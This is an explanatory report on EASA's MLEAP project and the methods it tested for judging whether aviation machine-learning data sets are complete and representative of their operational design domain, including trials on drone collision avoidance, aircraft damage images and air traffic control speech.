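# The MLEAP project's research on whether aviation machine-learning data is complete and representative

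## What was MLEAP asked to find out, and what do "complete" and "representative" mean?

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a research project on how a company could show that a machine-learning component is fit for safety-related use in aviation. It ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator. Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary, held the contract, and its partners were the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The budget was €1,457,400, according to EASA's factsheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded the project, and the European Commission left its management to EASA (EASA, 2024).

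The technical work had three parts. LNE studied how to tell whether the data used to train and test a component covers the conditions it will meet, and in the right proportions. Airbus Protect studied generalisation, meaning whether a model maintains its performance on inputs that were not in its training data. Numalis studied robustness and stability, meaning whether performance holds up when inputs are noisy, corrupted or unusual. All three groups tried their methods on collision avoidance for drones, damage detection on aircraft, and transcription of air traffic control speech.

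### Why approval turns on the data

With conventional aviation software, engineers write requirements, then write code that implements them, and regulators base their confidence on the link between the two. The industry calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. A trained neural network breaks this link because nobody writes the rule for distinguishing a runway from a taxiway. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts many numbers until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An inspector learns little from reading those numbers but can examine the examples. If they include no foggy nights, there is no particular reason to expect the network to behave well on a foggy night.

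EASA set out its response in March 2024 in *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist a human, while Level 2 systems work in a team with one and may act automatically under full human oversight. The paper extends development assurance to "learning assurance", which shifts part of the effort from the code to the data sets, the training and the checks on both. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. The guidance applies only to models that are frozen after approval and do not keep learning in service.

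Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down one arm from requirements to code and up the other through integration and tests. EASA uses a W for learned components, which adds steps for the learning. After setting the requirements, the developer manages the data, prepares the learning process, trains the model, and verifies it. The developer then converts the model into a form that runs on the target hardware, verifies it again, and makes an independent check of the data and learning before returning to the original requirements. Several of these steps repeat, since the team can need more data after a poor training run. LNE's task concerns the data management step and the independent check.

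The W sets objectives for an applicant (the company seeking approval) but gives much less detail on means of compliance, the ways an applicant can show it has met them. EASA acknowledged in the Concept Paper that some means were not yet available for the most critical uses. It would therefore at first accept components trained on labelled data only if they contained no items at the top assurance levels (A and B on the airborne scale). MLEAP was asked to find concrete means of compliance, and EASA said on its project page that it hoped this would eventually ease some of the limits.

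None of this is law. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, opens with a disclaimer that it expresses its authors' opinions and does not bind the agency. In the executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues add that the survey of data methods "is not prescriptive and does not pretend to be exhaustive". The Concept Paper is not definitive guidance either. The two documents also draw on each other. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper used MLEAP's interim report of May 2023 and anticipated more material from the final report, which came out two months after Issue 02 and takes its definitions from it.

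### The operational design domain

Whether data is "complete" and "representative" depends on the operating conditions it is meant to cover, which EASA defines at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work, such as the weather and airports for a landing aid. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the machine-learning component inside the system. It lists the operating parameters, with the range and distribution of each within which the component should work. It also records dependencies between parameters, since the range of one may depend on the value of another.

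The ODD usually has more parameters than the OD. A camera, for example, adds brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, which would not appear in a description of the flight. The ODD's ranges may be narrower than the OD's, such as when the model performs well enough only in better weather than the aircraft can fly in. In exceptional cases they may be wider, because training somewhat beyond the OD's limits can improve performance within them.

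The word "distribution" means that EASA's ODD has to give the frequency of conditions as well as their ranges. If it gave only ranges, one could check whether the data cover them. Frequencies are harder to know, and the Concept Paper names the lack of reliable information about them as one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness.

The ODD also fixes the vocabulary for unusual inputs:

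- An edge case is rare on one parameter.
- A corner case is rare on at least two parameters at once.
- An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter.
- A novelty lies inside every listed range, but would have fallen outside the ODD if its authors had thought of one more parameter.

Other researchers use these words differently. MLEAP's final report to EASA reviews work on automated driving by Heidecker and colleagues (2021), whose corner cases include people on cross-country skis crossing an icy road. That scene is hard partly because the training data contain no skiers, and an ODD with parameters only for light and weather would not cover them. MLEAP kept EASA's definitions, which are easier to apply because one can count how often a value occurs. But counting values of the listed parameters will not reveal a missing parameter. For example, a check that covers only clear sky,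 rain and fog would miss smoke from a burning field.

### The two definitions and their ISO counterparts

EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently "covers the entire space of the operational design domain" (ODD) for the intended application, so every region of the ODD must have enough data. The data quality requirements (DQRs), the written requirements that the applicant's data must meet, specify what is sufficient. EASA calls a data set representative if its "key characteristics" are distributed in a way "similar to" those of the inputs that the component will actually receive, so the proportions must match.

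Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so the applicant, who writes the DQRs, proposes how much coverage is enough. The applicant also proposes what "similar" and "key characteristics" mean. The two definitions use slightly different reference points, because completeness is measured against the ODD, which is a document, and representativeness against what the component will actually encounter. If the ODD has the frequencies wrong, data that match it perfectly will still be unrepresentative.

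LNE compared these definitions with the international standards, and MLEAP's final report to EASA finds them broadly in line. That verdict is generous for completeness. ISO/IEC 25012, a general data quality standard from 2008, defines completeness as how far the data about an entity supply a value for every expected attribute, and for "related entity instances", within a given "context of use". This definition is mainly about missing values. In a study of health records that the report cites, Nobles and colleagues (2015) measured completeness as the percentage of visits to a medical facility that were in the database with every appropriate field filled in. A table of 10,000 daytime landings with no blank cells is complete by that standard, but badly incomplete by EASA's if the ODD includes night.

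The two definitions can agree if "related entity instances" includes landings that nobody recorded. Emran (2015), another of the report's sources, counts individuals missing relative to a reference population as one of four kinds of missing value. The others are blank entries, absent attribute-value pairs, and attributes or entities missing from the database's design. But on that reading, whether the data is complete depends on the "context of use", which the standard does not define. EASA tries to define it with the ODD, which is probably the most useful thing the aviation definition adds.

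Representativeness is not among the fifteen quality attributes in ISO/IEC 25012. ISO/IEC 5259-2, a newer standard for machine learning that was still a draft while MLEAP worked, described it as the degree to which a training data set reflects the target population under study. EASA uses the same idea but applies it to three data sets: the training set, the validation set (for tuning the model's settings) and the test set (for measuring the finished model). Including the test set matters because, while an unrepresentative training set may produce a worse model, an unrepresentative test set produces a wrong figure for how good the model is, and the applicant would present that figure to the regulator.

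MLEAP also warns against confusing representativeness with relevance, which is about whether the chosen features are good predictors. Some papers use "representative features" to mean only features that predict well. One list in the Concept Paper slightly blurs the terms in a similar way, explaining "the data relevance to support the intended use" as completeness and representativeness.

### The objectives, and a numbering trap

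The final report assigns three of EASA's objectives to LNE's task, and their numbers agree with the published Issue 02:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD and, where applicable, trace them to those of the OD |
| DA-04 | Write the DQRs, including those on origin, annotation, accuracy, traceability, protection from corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the three data sets |
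| DM-07 | Verify the data throughout data management, so that they meet the DQRs and the other requirements |

Elsewhere, though, the final report cites "DM-13-1" and "DM-13-2" as the passages on completeness and representativeness. Those numbers come from the consultation draft of Issue 02, where EASA numbered data verification DM-13. In the published text, the passages are DM-07-1 and DM-07-2. The report also quotes the draft's wording that completeness and representativeness "are prerequisites" for performance on unseen data. The published version makes assessing them the prerequisite, which is slightly less demanding.

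DM-07-1 suggests that one way to check completeness is to divide the space of operating parameters into cells and count the data points in each. DM-07-2 describes representative data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The words in parentheses matter because uniform sampling in the everyday sense would give every condition equal weight, which is not what the definition of representativeness requires.

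### A worked example

In this invented example, a camera recognises runways, and its ODD has two parameters, light and weather. Light is day 90% of the time and night 10%. Weather is clear 80% of the time, rainy 15% and foggy 5%. Assuming the two are independent, foggy nights make up 10% × 5% = 0.5% of operations. The applicant's DQRs call for at least 30 images of each combination of light and weather. The team starts with 1,000 images in the operational proportions, then adds 15 of rainy nights and 25 of foggy nights.

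| Combination | Share of operations | First data set | After additions | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 72% | 720 | 720 | 69.2% |
| Day, rain | 13.5% | 135 | 135 | 13.0% |
| Day, fog | 4.5% | 45 | 45 | 4.3% |
| Night, clear | 8% | 80 | 80 | 7.7% |
| Night, rain | 1.5% | 15 | 30 | 2.9% |
| Night, fog | 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 2.9% |

The first data set is as representative as it could be, but it is incomplete. Its five images of foggy nights are too few for a model to learn much from or to be tested on. If the model fails on one foggy-night image in five, it has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of getting all five right, and the test would miss the weakness. With 30 images, that chance is about one in 800.

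The enlarged set of 1,040 images is complete, but whether it is still representative depends on how one reads "similar". Foggy nights now make up 2.9% of the images, nearly six times their share of operations. Taken separately, night rises only from 10% to 13.5% and fog from 5% to 7.2%, so the set would pass a rule that allows each parameter to differ by five percentage points. It would fail a chi-square test on the six combinations, which compares the actual counts with those expected from the operational shares. The statistic is about 133, well above the 5% significance threshold of about 11, and foggy nights account for 118 of it.

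The distortion carries through to the test results. Suppose the model fails on 20% of foggy nights and on 1% of everything else. Its failure rate would be about 1.1% in service, but about 1.5% on a test set with the new proportions. This is easy to correct by weighting the result for each combination by its operational share, whereas weighting cannot make up for missing images. For a test set, erring towards coverage therefore seems the easier mistake to correct, provided that the applicant knows the true shares.

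The applicant can make the data both complete and representative by collecting more of everything. If foggy nights account for 0.5% of operations, getting 30 images of them means collecting 6,000 images in total, six times the original effort. Even then, random collection would reach 30 only about half the time. The total needed rises quickly for rarer corner cases.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If fog were twice as common at night as the ODD supposes, foggy nights would be 1% of operations, and the first data set would be unrepresentative because it would have half the foggy nights it should. Its totals for night and for fog would still be nearly correct, so checking them would be unlikely to reveal the problem. The ODD therefore has to record dependencies between conditions as well as their ranges.

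EASA asks applicants to consider both properties in each of the three data sets, and suggests adding altered copies of existing images or synthetic data where either is lacking. The Concept Paper does not specify how far an applicant may change the proportions of the data to add examples where there are too few. The applicant must set that limit in the DQRs and justify it.

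## Which ways of measuring completeness and representativeness did the project find?

LNE began with the literature. It reviewed more than 80 references and found few that set out to measure either property. Most deal with data quality in general or with a single step of data preparation. LNE therefore organised the survey around factors, meaning the decisions and steps that change how much data a team needs or alter the data it has. MLEAP's final report to EASA lists more than fifteen, in three groups:

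- **Technical requirements:** the component's task, the model architecture, the number of input dimensions, and the intended autonomy, performance, robustness and stability.
- **Data processes:** writing the requirements, improving the data, synthesising new data, sampling, labelling and pre-processing.
- **Other data quality requirements:** balance, relevance, diversity and currentness (whether the data is recent enough).

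A "selection grid" sums up the result. For each factor, it lists the property affected, the direction of the effect and any methods for assessing it. For each method, it lists the kinds of data that suit it. LNE kept 19 of roughly 60 sources for possible testing. It dropped some of the others because they were weak, but it also dropped methods for text because the project had no text application, and methods for synthetic data because they were out of scope. LNE found no method that takes account of the intended autonomy, robustness or stability, and suggested that data quality requirements (DQRs) might list such factors as points for attention instead of prescribing a check.

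### Steps that help one property and harm the other

Data imputation replaces missing values with estimates, such as the mean or the most common value. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 landing records come from fog, and that the fog made the weather sensor fail on 25 of them. If the team fills those blanks with "clear", the table has no gaps, but the recorded share of fog is 2.5% instead of 5%. Deleting the 25 records would lower the share almost as much. Statisticians call such values "missing not at random". Santos and colleagues (2019), whose review is in the grid, distinguish them from values missing completely at random, which a team can delete with little effect on the proportions. The team therefore needs to know why the values are missing. Even then, imputation improves completeness only in the ISO sense of having no missing values, because it adds no usable examples of fog.

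Robustness targets cause a different conflict. To meet them, a team collects or duplicates rare cases, which improves coverage but shifts the proportions, as the extra foggy nights did in the runway example. The final report cites Rao and Frtunikj (2018), who argue that for self-driving cars, the amount of data on anomalous events matters more than the total amount. The report adds that improving results on rare cases must not worsen results on common ones.

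The draft ISO standard for machine-learning data defines balance as an even spread of values. This conflicts with representativeness wherever values are unevenly spread in real operations. Dickinson and colleagues (2012) discuss a survey of a mostly female company, where adding men would make the sample more balanced but less like the workforce. They suggest using a power analysis to calculate the fewest men needed to detect an effect of a given size. Of the methods the project found, this comes closest to a rule for how far a team may distort its data.

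### Counting gaps

Heinrich and colleagues (2018) compared data quality metrics and settled on a simple one for completeness:

C = 1 − T/N

N is the number of samples, and T is the number with at least one missing value. If 40 of 1,000 samples are incomplete, C is 0.96. Like the ISO definition, this measures only missing values, not how well the data cover the operational design domain (ODD).

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) gives a method that does address coverage. It describes a data set by patterns, which fix some parameters and leave others open. In the runway example, "night, any weather" is a pattern, and "night, fog" is a more specific one. A pattern's coverage is the number of samples that match it. A pattern is a maximal uncovered pattern (MUP) if its coverage is below a threshold τ, but opening any one of its fixed parameters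 gives a pattern with coverage of at least τ. The user sets τ, and the paper suggests about 30 as a rule of thumb.

With that threshold, the first runway data set has two MUPs: rainy nights, with 15 images, and foggy nights, with 5. The more general patterns all meet the threshold, with 100 images of night, 150 of rain and 50 of fog. If the threshold rises to 60, fog as a whole becomes a MUP, and foggy nights drop off the list because they are part of that larger gap. Listing only the most general gaps keeps the list short and shows the team where the broadest shortages are.

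Asudeh and colleagues give three search algorithms, all of which exploit the fact that a pattern cannot have more samples than a more general one:

- **Pattern-Breaker** starts from the most general pattern and works down, abandoning a branch once its coverage falls below τ. It is slow when the data covers most patterns.
- **Pattern-Combiner** starts from the full combinations and adds their counts to get the more general ones, stopping when a pattern reaches τ. It is slow when most patterns are uncovered.
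- **DeepDiver** goes down one path until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs until it finds a MUP. It can then skip everything above and below that MUP.

No algorithm can guarantee a fast search, because the list of MUPs can itself be enormous. The paper proves this with a data set of n rows and n yes/no parameters that has n + C(n, n/2) MUPs, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half the parameters. For n = 20 that is 184,776 MUPs from twenty rows. (The authors put the total above 2ⁿ, which is too high, but the growth is still exponential.)

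Even with a fast search, collecting the data would remain a problem. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, full combinations, so thirty images of each would total about 293 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, identifies the same obstacle in EASA's suggestion to divide the parameter space into cells.

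The usual solution is to require coverage only of small combinations of parameter values. Ten five-valued parameters have just 1,125 pairs of values, and because each image contains 45 pairs, 750 ideally chosen images could supply 30 examples of every pair. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses pairwise coverage as its test of completeness. However, a team could cover every pair and still have no images of some combinations of three or more conditions, such as a wet runway at dawn with the sun low behind cloud. Asudeh and colleagues let the user choose how many parameters to combine, but the user needs a safety argument for that choice, because the mathematics does not provide one.

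The search needs an expert to remove impossible combinations from the list. A low sun and full night, for example, cannot occur together, so their pattern will always be empty. People must also choose the parameters and divide continuous ones, such as visibility, into bands, and different bands can produce different MUPs. For photographs, someone must first label each image with its conditions.

Such gaps affect performance. Asudeh and colleagues studied criminal records of the sort used to predict reoffending, and found that a classifier with acceptable results on a random test set could do badly on minority groups. Adding data for those groups improved the classifier. MLEAP's report also suggests that varying the threshold allows a detailed study of representativeness, but this seems to overstate what the method can show. The same threshold applies to clear days and foggy nights, so passing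 it shows nothing about their proportions in the data.

### Comparing proportions

Shannon entropy measures how evenly samples are spread over categories. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the samples. With six combinations of light and weather, the maximum is 2.58 bits, when all six are equally common. The first runway set, which matches operations exactly, has an entropy of only 1.35 bits. A team that tried to maximise entropy would make foggy nights a sixth of its images, 33 times their real share. Entropy also doesn't depend on which category has which share, so swapping the numbers of clear days and foggy nights leaves it unchanged.

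It can still help find uneven data. Dourado Filho and Calumby (2022) use it on image sets to distinguish imbalance between classes from imbalance between sub-types within a class. For example, a set might have equal numbers of dents and scratches but show nearly all the dents on one part of the aircraft. The method requires sub-type labels, which cost money and may be hard to define for other kinds of data.

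Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds the missing reference by comparing the shares q in the data with the shares p in operations. It is calculated as D = Σ p log₂(p/q) and is zero when the shares match. The table shows these measures for four versions of the runway data.

| Runway data set | MUPs at a threshold of 30 | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from operations (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational proportions, 1,000 images | Rainy nights, foggy nights | 1.35 | 0 |
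| After the additions, 1,040 images | None | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| Equal numbers, 1,002 images | None | 2.58 | 1.23 |
| Clear days and foggy nights swapped, 1,000 images | Clear days, rainy nights | 1.35 | 5.13 |

KL divergence depends only on proportions, so a set of 200 images with a single foggy night would also score zero. It therefore needs to be used with a coverage check. KL divergence also has no natural pass mark, so the applicant would have to justify accepting a score of 0.03 but not 1.23.

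Where no operational shares exist, a team can compare two data sets with each other. Cabitza and colleagues (2021) do this with a metric built on KL divergence. Mountrakis and Xi (2013) count how many samples of one set lie within a radius r of each sample of the other, and treat a sample with few neighbours as poorly represented. The result depends on r, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because points end up at similar distances from one another.

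Two sets may also agree only because they came from the same source. Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, measured the divergence between the training and test parts of five public image sets. In one, a set of street photographs of house numbers, the two parts overlapped almost completely. Its makers had gathered the photographs together and split them at random, so the overlap was no evidence that either part represented house numbers worldwide.

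Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data varies most, and analysts plot the samples along two or three of them. Catania and colleagues (2022) treat an even scatter as a sign of representativeness, and an analyst can look for empty regions that might be gaps in the data. But landings are not spread evenly across weather conditions, so a representative sample of them should cluster around clear days. Each axis also combines several parameters, which makes it hard to tell which condition an empty region represents. MLEAP's report still describes PCA as a reasonable rule of thumb for learning about a data set's limits, which seems fair if analysts use the plot only to decide what to investigate further.

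### Measures that use a trained model

Several methods in the grid measure the data indirectly, using a trained network's activations, which are the numerical outputs its neurons produce for each image. Photographs do not come labelled for conditions such as blur or glare, but a team can analyse the activations without adding those labels.

Pei and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a chosen level, in a tool called DeepXplore. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. The analogy is loose, because a line of code usually implements some requirement and a neuron has none attached to it. A small dataset can also reach high neuron coverage. Mani and colleagues recount that Sun and colleagues reached 100% with 25 random images of handwritten digits, after small adjustments where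 neurons had stayed inactive, even though 25 images cannot cover much of an ODD.

DeepGauge, a 2018 tool, measures neuron coverage in finer detail by dividing each neuron's range of training activations into bands and counting the bands that new inputs reach. LNE wanted only one neuron-coverage method, so it left out DeepGauge's and kept DeepXplore's, which was simpler. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes many later variants, including NeuraL Coverage, which combines the variance of each neuron's output with the correlations between neurons.

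Even with this extra detail, it is still unclear what the scores mean. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises NeuraL Coverage because its value can change when the same inputs arrive in a different order, and because it has no known upper limit. Both are serious problems for certification, because a property of a data set should not depend on the order of the files, and an applicant cannot say when coverage is sufficient without a maximum. The amount of computation is another problem. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for one criterion that compares pairs of inputs grows with the square of both the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

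Mani and colleagues preferred to look at where the samples fall in the network's feature space, the set of activations in one of its last layers. They proposed four metrics for test data:

- **Equivalence partitioning** is nᵢk/n, where nᵢ is the number of samples in class i, k the number of classes and n the total. The ideal is 1 for every class.
- **Centroid positioning** is the share of a class's samples within a radius r of the class's average position. The authors want this to be low, since such samples are usually easy.
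- **Boundary conditioning** is the share of a class's samples that the model classifies with a confidence between two set limits. The authors want many of these doubtful cases.
- **Pairwise boundary conditioning** is the same measure for each pair of classes.

Equivalence partitioning requires balanced classes. If 900 of 1,000 inspection photographs show no damage, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, even if damage appears in a tenth of actual inspections. LNE noted this bias and doubted that the requirement should apply strictly. The authors set the radius and confidence limits by experiment and acknowledge that other values could change the results. The metrics apply only to classification.

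A more serious problem is that these scores depend on the model as well as the data. If further training makes the model more confident, fewer images fall near a boundary, and the same test set scores worse. EASA defines completeness against the ODD, which does not change when the model improves. The main evidence is also hard to interpret. On new samples near the boundaries, accuracy fell to about 10% on the ten-class sets, the same as guessing. But those samples were generated in feature space, and some may not correspond to any real image.

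Slice Tuner, by Tae and Whang (2021), instead tracks the curve of a model's error as it trains on each "slice" of the data, such as night images. When the curve for one slice flattens, the tool moves to another. This helps a team decide what data to collect next, but the tool can't assess a condition that is missing from the data, because there is no curve to track. Feature-space methods have the same weakness to some degree, since a network trained without examples of smoke may not have learned features that distinguish smoke from cloud.

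Using the model in this way can also compromise the test set. Suppose a team finds that certain test images activate unusual neurons, collects similar images for training, and then tests again on the original set. The score will probably rise, but it will no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar data, because the team used the test images to guide development. MLEAP's report warns that analysing data through a model must leave the validation set, and above all the test set, independent. It is safer to run the analysis on the training data and leave the test set out.

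### The unknown real distribution

The KL figures in the table were easy to calculate because the example included the true operational shares, which real applicants seldom have. EASA's report concludes that none of the sampling methods can assess a data set in absolute terms without outside information about real conditions. Some of that information exists, such as airport weather records, but there are no records of how often vibration will blur the images from a camera that has not yet flown.

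Rare conditions are the hardest to estimate. If a condition occurs in 0.5% of landings, a team would need records of about 19,000 independent landings to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence. To estimate the frequency of foggy nights at each kind of airport, it would need that many landings for each kind.

A team can instead state the distribution it believes is right and test the data against it. The 2026 paper *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* sets target distributions, then looks for regions where the simulated data falls short of them. Others can then inspect the assumptions, though the targets still need evidence. The paper checks representativeness for individual parameters and completeness for pairs of parameters. Even together, these checks could miss a wrong assumption about how conditions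 combine, such as how often fog occurs at night.

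## What happened when the methods were tried on aviation data?

LNE tested the methods in three stages. It started with small public data sets that it could check by hand, such as the records of 891 Titanic passengers. It then moved to larger sets that it already knew well, to see whether a method could handle more data, and finally to the three aviation applications. Few methods went through all three stages, and of those described below, only entropy did. The speech work stopped at a small set of voice commands. For collision avoidance, LNE found no good substitute for the aviation data and went straight to it.

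### The three applications and their data

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It uses lookup tables with seven inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous instruction. The tables give the drone one of five instructions: carry on, or turn left or right, gently or sharply. They take up 2 GB, which is a lot for a drone, so the application replaces them with 45 small neural networks that should give the same instructions.

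MLEAP's final report to EASA treats the operational design domain (ODD) as fully known, and the size of one table supports this. The table has 94,404,960 rows, exactly the product of the numbers of distinct values that LNE found for its six inputs (10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 41), so it appears to contain every combination once. Five such tables, one for each previous instruction, would have about 472 million rows, but the report gives a total of 600 million points.

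The ranges in the report's list of inputs match the data less well. The list has distances up to 60,760 feet, but the data go up to 185,318 feet, and as many as a quarter of the rows may lie beyond the listed limit. The drone's own speed starts at 100 feet per second in the list and at 50 in the data. The list and the tables may come from different versions of the system, but if the list is the ODD, a large part of a data set described as complete consists of outliers.

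AVI (automated visual inspection) is an Airbus project to detect damage in photographs of aircraft. The training data consist of 28 images showing 440 lightning strikes and 3,659 images containing 1,225 dents, so at least 2,434 of the 3,659 show no dent. Elsewhere the report gives a total of 1,734 dents, probably because that figure includes the validation and test images. The operational design domain (ODD) covers indoor and outdoor pictures with acceptable lighting and blur, and the requirements include night-time and changing weather. But the images are not tagged as indoor or outdoor, so LNE could not count each kind.

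ATC-STT transcribes air traffic control speech. Its ODD lists types of noise, accents, speech rates and the names of checkpoints at particular airports. The report lists 114.8 hours of Airbus recordings in one table, but 100 hours with French accents plus 50 with Chinese accents a few pages later. None of the recordings comes from an emergency. This is a serious gap unless the ODD excludes emergencies, and it can be found without any special method.

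Airbus does not share the speech or the inspection images, so outsiders cannot repeat most of the aviation tests. The report lists four open sets of air traffic control speech as alternatives, but they total only about 34 hours, and none is listed as including Chinese-accented speech.

The table shows where LNE ran each method. LNE also tried a risk-based checklist, which the next section covers, on ACAS Xu and the speech data.

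| Method | Practice data | ACAS Xu | AVI | ATC-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf tool (Cleanlab) | Handwritten digits | No | Yes | No |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Gas sensor readings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for maximal uncovered patterns (MUPs) | Titanic passengers | No | No | Yes |
| Entropy | Everyday objects, then plants | No | Yes | No |
| Similarity of speech recordings | Voice commands | No | No | No |
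| Neuron coverage | Handwritten digits | No | Lightning strikes only | No |
| Feature-space metrics | Handwritten digits | No | In part | No |

### An off-the-shelf tool

LNE selected two tools, Whylogs and Cleanlab, but tested only Cleanlab. Whylogs mainly monitors a data set as it changes over time, and the project could have tried only a few of its features.

Cleanlab looks for outliers and near-duplicates by comparing each sample with its nearest neighbours, and for wrong labels by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, it flagged 3,445 problems: 2,602 outliers, 722 near-duplicates, 120 labelling errors and one sample that supposedly broke the assumption of independent sampling. LNE dismissed the last finding as impossible for this data set. Some of the other findings were useful, such as an apparent 7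 labelled 4.

The results depended heavily on the model. When LNE replaced a classifier that was 97% accurate with one that was 75% accurate, most of the images Cleanlab flagged as outliers were easily legible digits, and the pairs it flagged as near-duplicates included 0s paired with 1s. A team therefore needs a nearly finished model before it can trust Cleanlab's results, and by then collecting more data is expensive.

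Cleanlab found no wrong labels in the AVI test images, so LNE also ran it on the training and validation images, but warned that the results would not be reliable. The model had already trained on most of the AVI images, which made its predictions a poor check on their labels. Cleanlab flagged three labels, but all three were correct, and the model had missed damage that a person had marked.

Cleanlab's checks on the pictures themselves were more informative:

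| Images flagged | Dents: training | Dents: validation | Dents: test | Lightning: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in set | 3,659 | 1,044 | 522 | 28 |
| Blurry | 284 | 68 | 35 | 0 |
| Odd size | 231 | 73 | 22 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate | 143 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LNE concluded that the three sets of dent images still represented one another because they had similar problems. As with the house-number photographs in the previous section, this similarity is not evidence that the images represent aircraft in service. LNE was more worried about the lightning images, because two near-duplicates among 28 images noticeably reduce the variety.

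LNE's discussion understates how much two rows of the table matter for the ODD. The ODD admits only pictures with acceptable blur, so either the 387 blurry dent images do not belong in the data or somebody needs to define "acceptable". Cleanlab found no dark images in any of the sets, although the system has to work at night. Inspectors may have used lamps, but this cannot be confirmed without tags.

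### Looking for gaps

LNE expected PCA to turn the ACAS Xu data into an even cloud of points, because the data were supposed to be complete. Instead, the plot showed vertical lines with clear gaps between some of them, and the first component accounted for nearly all the variance. To rule out a mistake in how it was using PCA, LNE ran the method on 13,910 gas sensor readings, and PCA behaved normally. LNE then noticed that each ACAS Xu variable takes only between 5 and 41 distinct values, which probably explained the gaps. It called the result inconclusive and put off checking whether the variables had been normalised to comparable scales.

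Normalisation probably explains the rest, because the variance PCA captures depends on the units. In these tables, distance has a standard deviation of 44,918 feet, compared with about 390 feet per second for the speeds and 1.9 radians for the angles. Unless LNE rescaled them, distance would make up more than 99.9% of the variance in these inputs. The plot would then mostly show the 39 distances in the table, which are close together at short range and far apart at long range. On this reading, the gaps come from the spacing the designers chose, not from missing data.

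For AVI, LNE cut out each marked area of damage, converted it to greyscale and padded it with zeros to a common size. The points for dents formed a fairly even cloud. The points for lightning strikes formed a tight cluster with a few others thinly scattered, which LNE read as poor coverage or an unrepresentative sample. LNE then augmented the data by adding altered copies of existing images, 20 for each lightning image and 5 for each dent image, and repeated the analysis. The lightning points filled out into a clear shape, while the dent cloud changed shape. LNE took this as a sign that the lightning data had become more complete and the dent data possibly less representative.

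Both conclusions are open to doubt. Padding made up about 75% of a typical crop, and the plot may largely reflect the size of the crops, because a pixel that is padding in a small crop and bright metal in a large one varies a lot. LNE had expected the padding not to matter because zeros add no variance. The copies also add no new aircraft, paint or lightning strikes, so they can fill a gap in a plot while the corresponding gap in the ODD remains.

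The AVI images had too few labels for a MUP search. LNE wrote its own software for the search and checked it on the Titanic records, using sex, class and survival. The results matched the known history; for example, only 109 of the 342 survivors were men. But LNE set the thresholds at 223, 446 and 669 passengers, or 25%, 50% and 75% of the total. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30, so this was more a test of the software than a search for rare cases.

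LNE searched combinations of speaker gender, role and accent in the speech data and found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. This is probably the most useful result from any of the aviation tests, because the team can use it to decide which speakers to record or test separately. The shortage of women with Chinese accents matters most, since the system's requirements specify French and Chinese accents.

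The results for roles are harder to trust. LNE found too few recordings for the roles coded M, P and G, and many with no known role. It had no key to the codes and guessed that P meant pilot. But another part of MLEAP's final report to EASA lists 41,152 of 75,836 recordings under the code P, more than for any other role. Either the two analyses used different data or one of them is wrong. The threshold and counts from the MUP search would settle the question, but the report gives neither.

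LNE also found that 8% of the values in the Titanic records were missing, but 79% of passengers lacked at least one, usually the cabin number. It did not repeat this measurement on the aviation data, which it said had no such problem. However, the unknown roles and the absent indoor and outdoor tags are missing values too, even if the recordings and photographs themselves may have none. These gaps are a large part of why LNE could not check coverage properly.

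### Entropy

LNE first calculated entropy on CIFAR-100, a public set of small photographs in 20 groups, each with five types of object. Because the five types are equally common, every group had the maximum entropy, log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. LNE also calculated each image's entropy, which measures how varied its pixels are.

LNE then used the image scores to compare two parts of ROSE, a set of plant photographs from a robotics contest it had organised. One team had used an ordinary colour sensor and the other a false-colour camera, but the scores were similar. LNE concluded that one team's images could be considered representative of the other's, and that a model trained on either might do about as well on both. That conclusion is too strong, because two pictures can have equally varied pixels and show different things. LNE recommended using other metrics as well, but it did not train a model on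 one team's images and test it on the other's.

The AVI images averaged about 7 bits, and the highest scores were close to 8. LNE compared these scores with upper limits based on the number of pixels, which were 19.6 bits for the dent images and 23.9 for the larger lightning images. The scores were less than half these limits, so LNE judged the images to be simple, and thought this fitted small areas of damage on plain fuselages photographed indoors.

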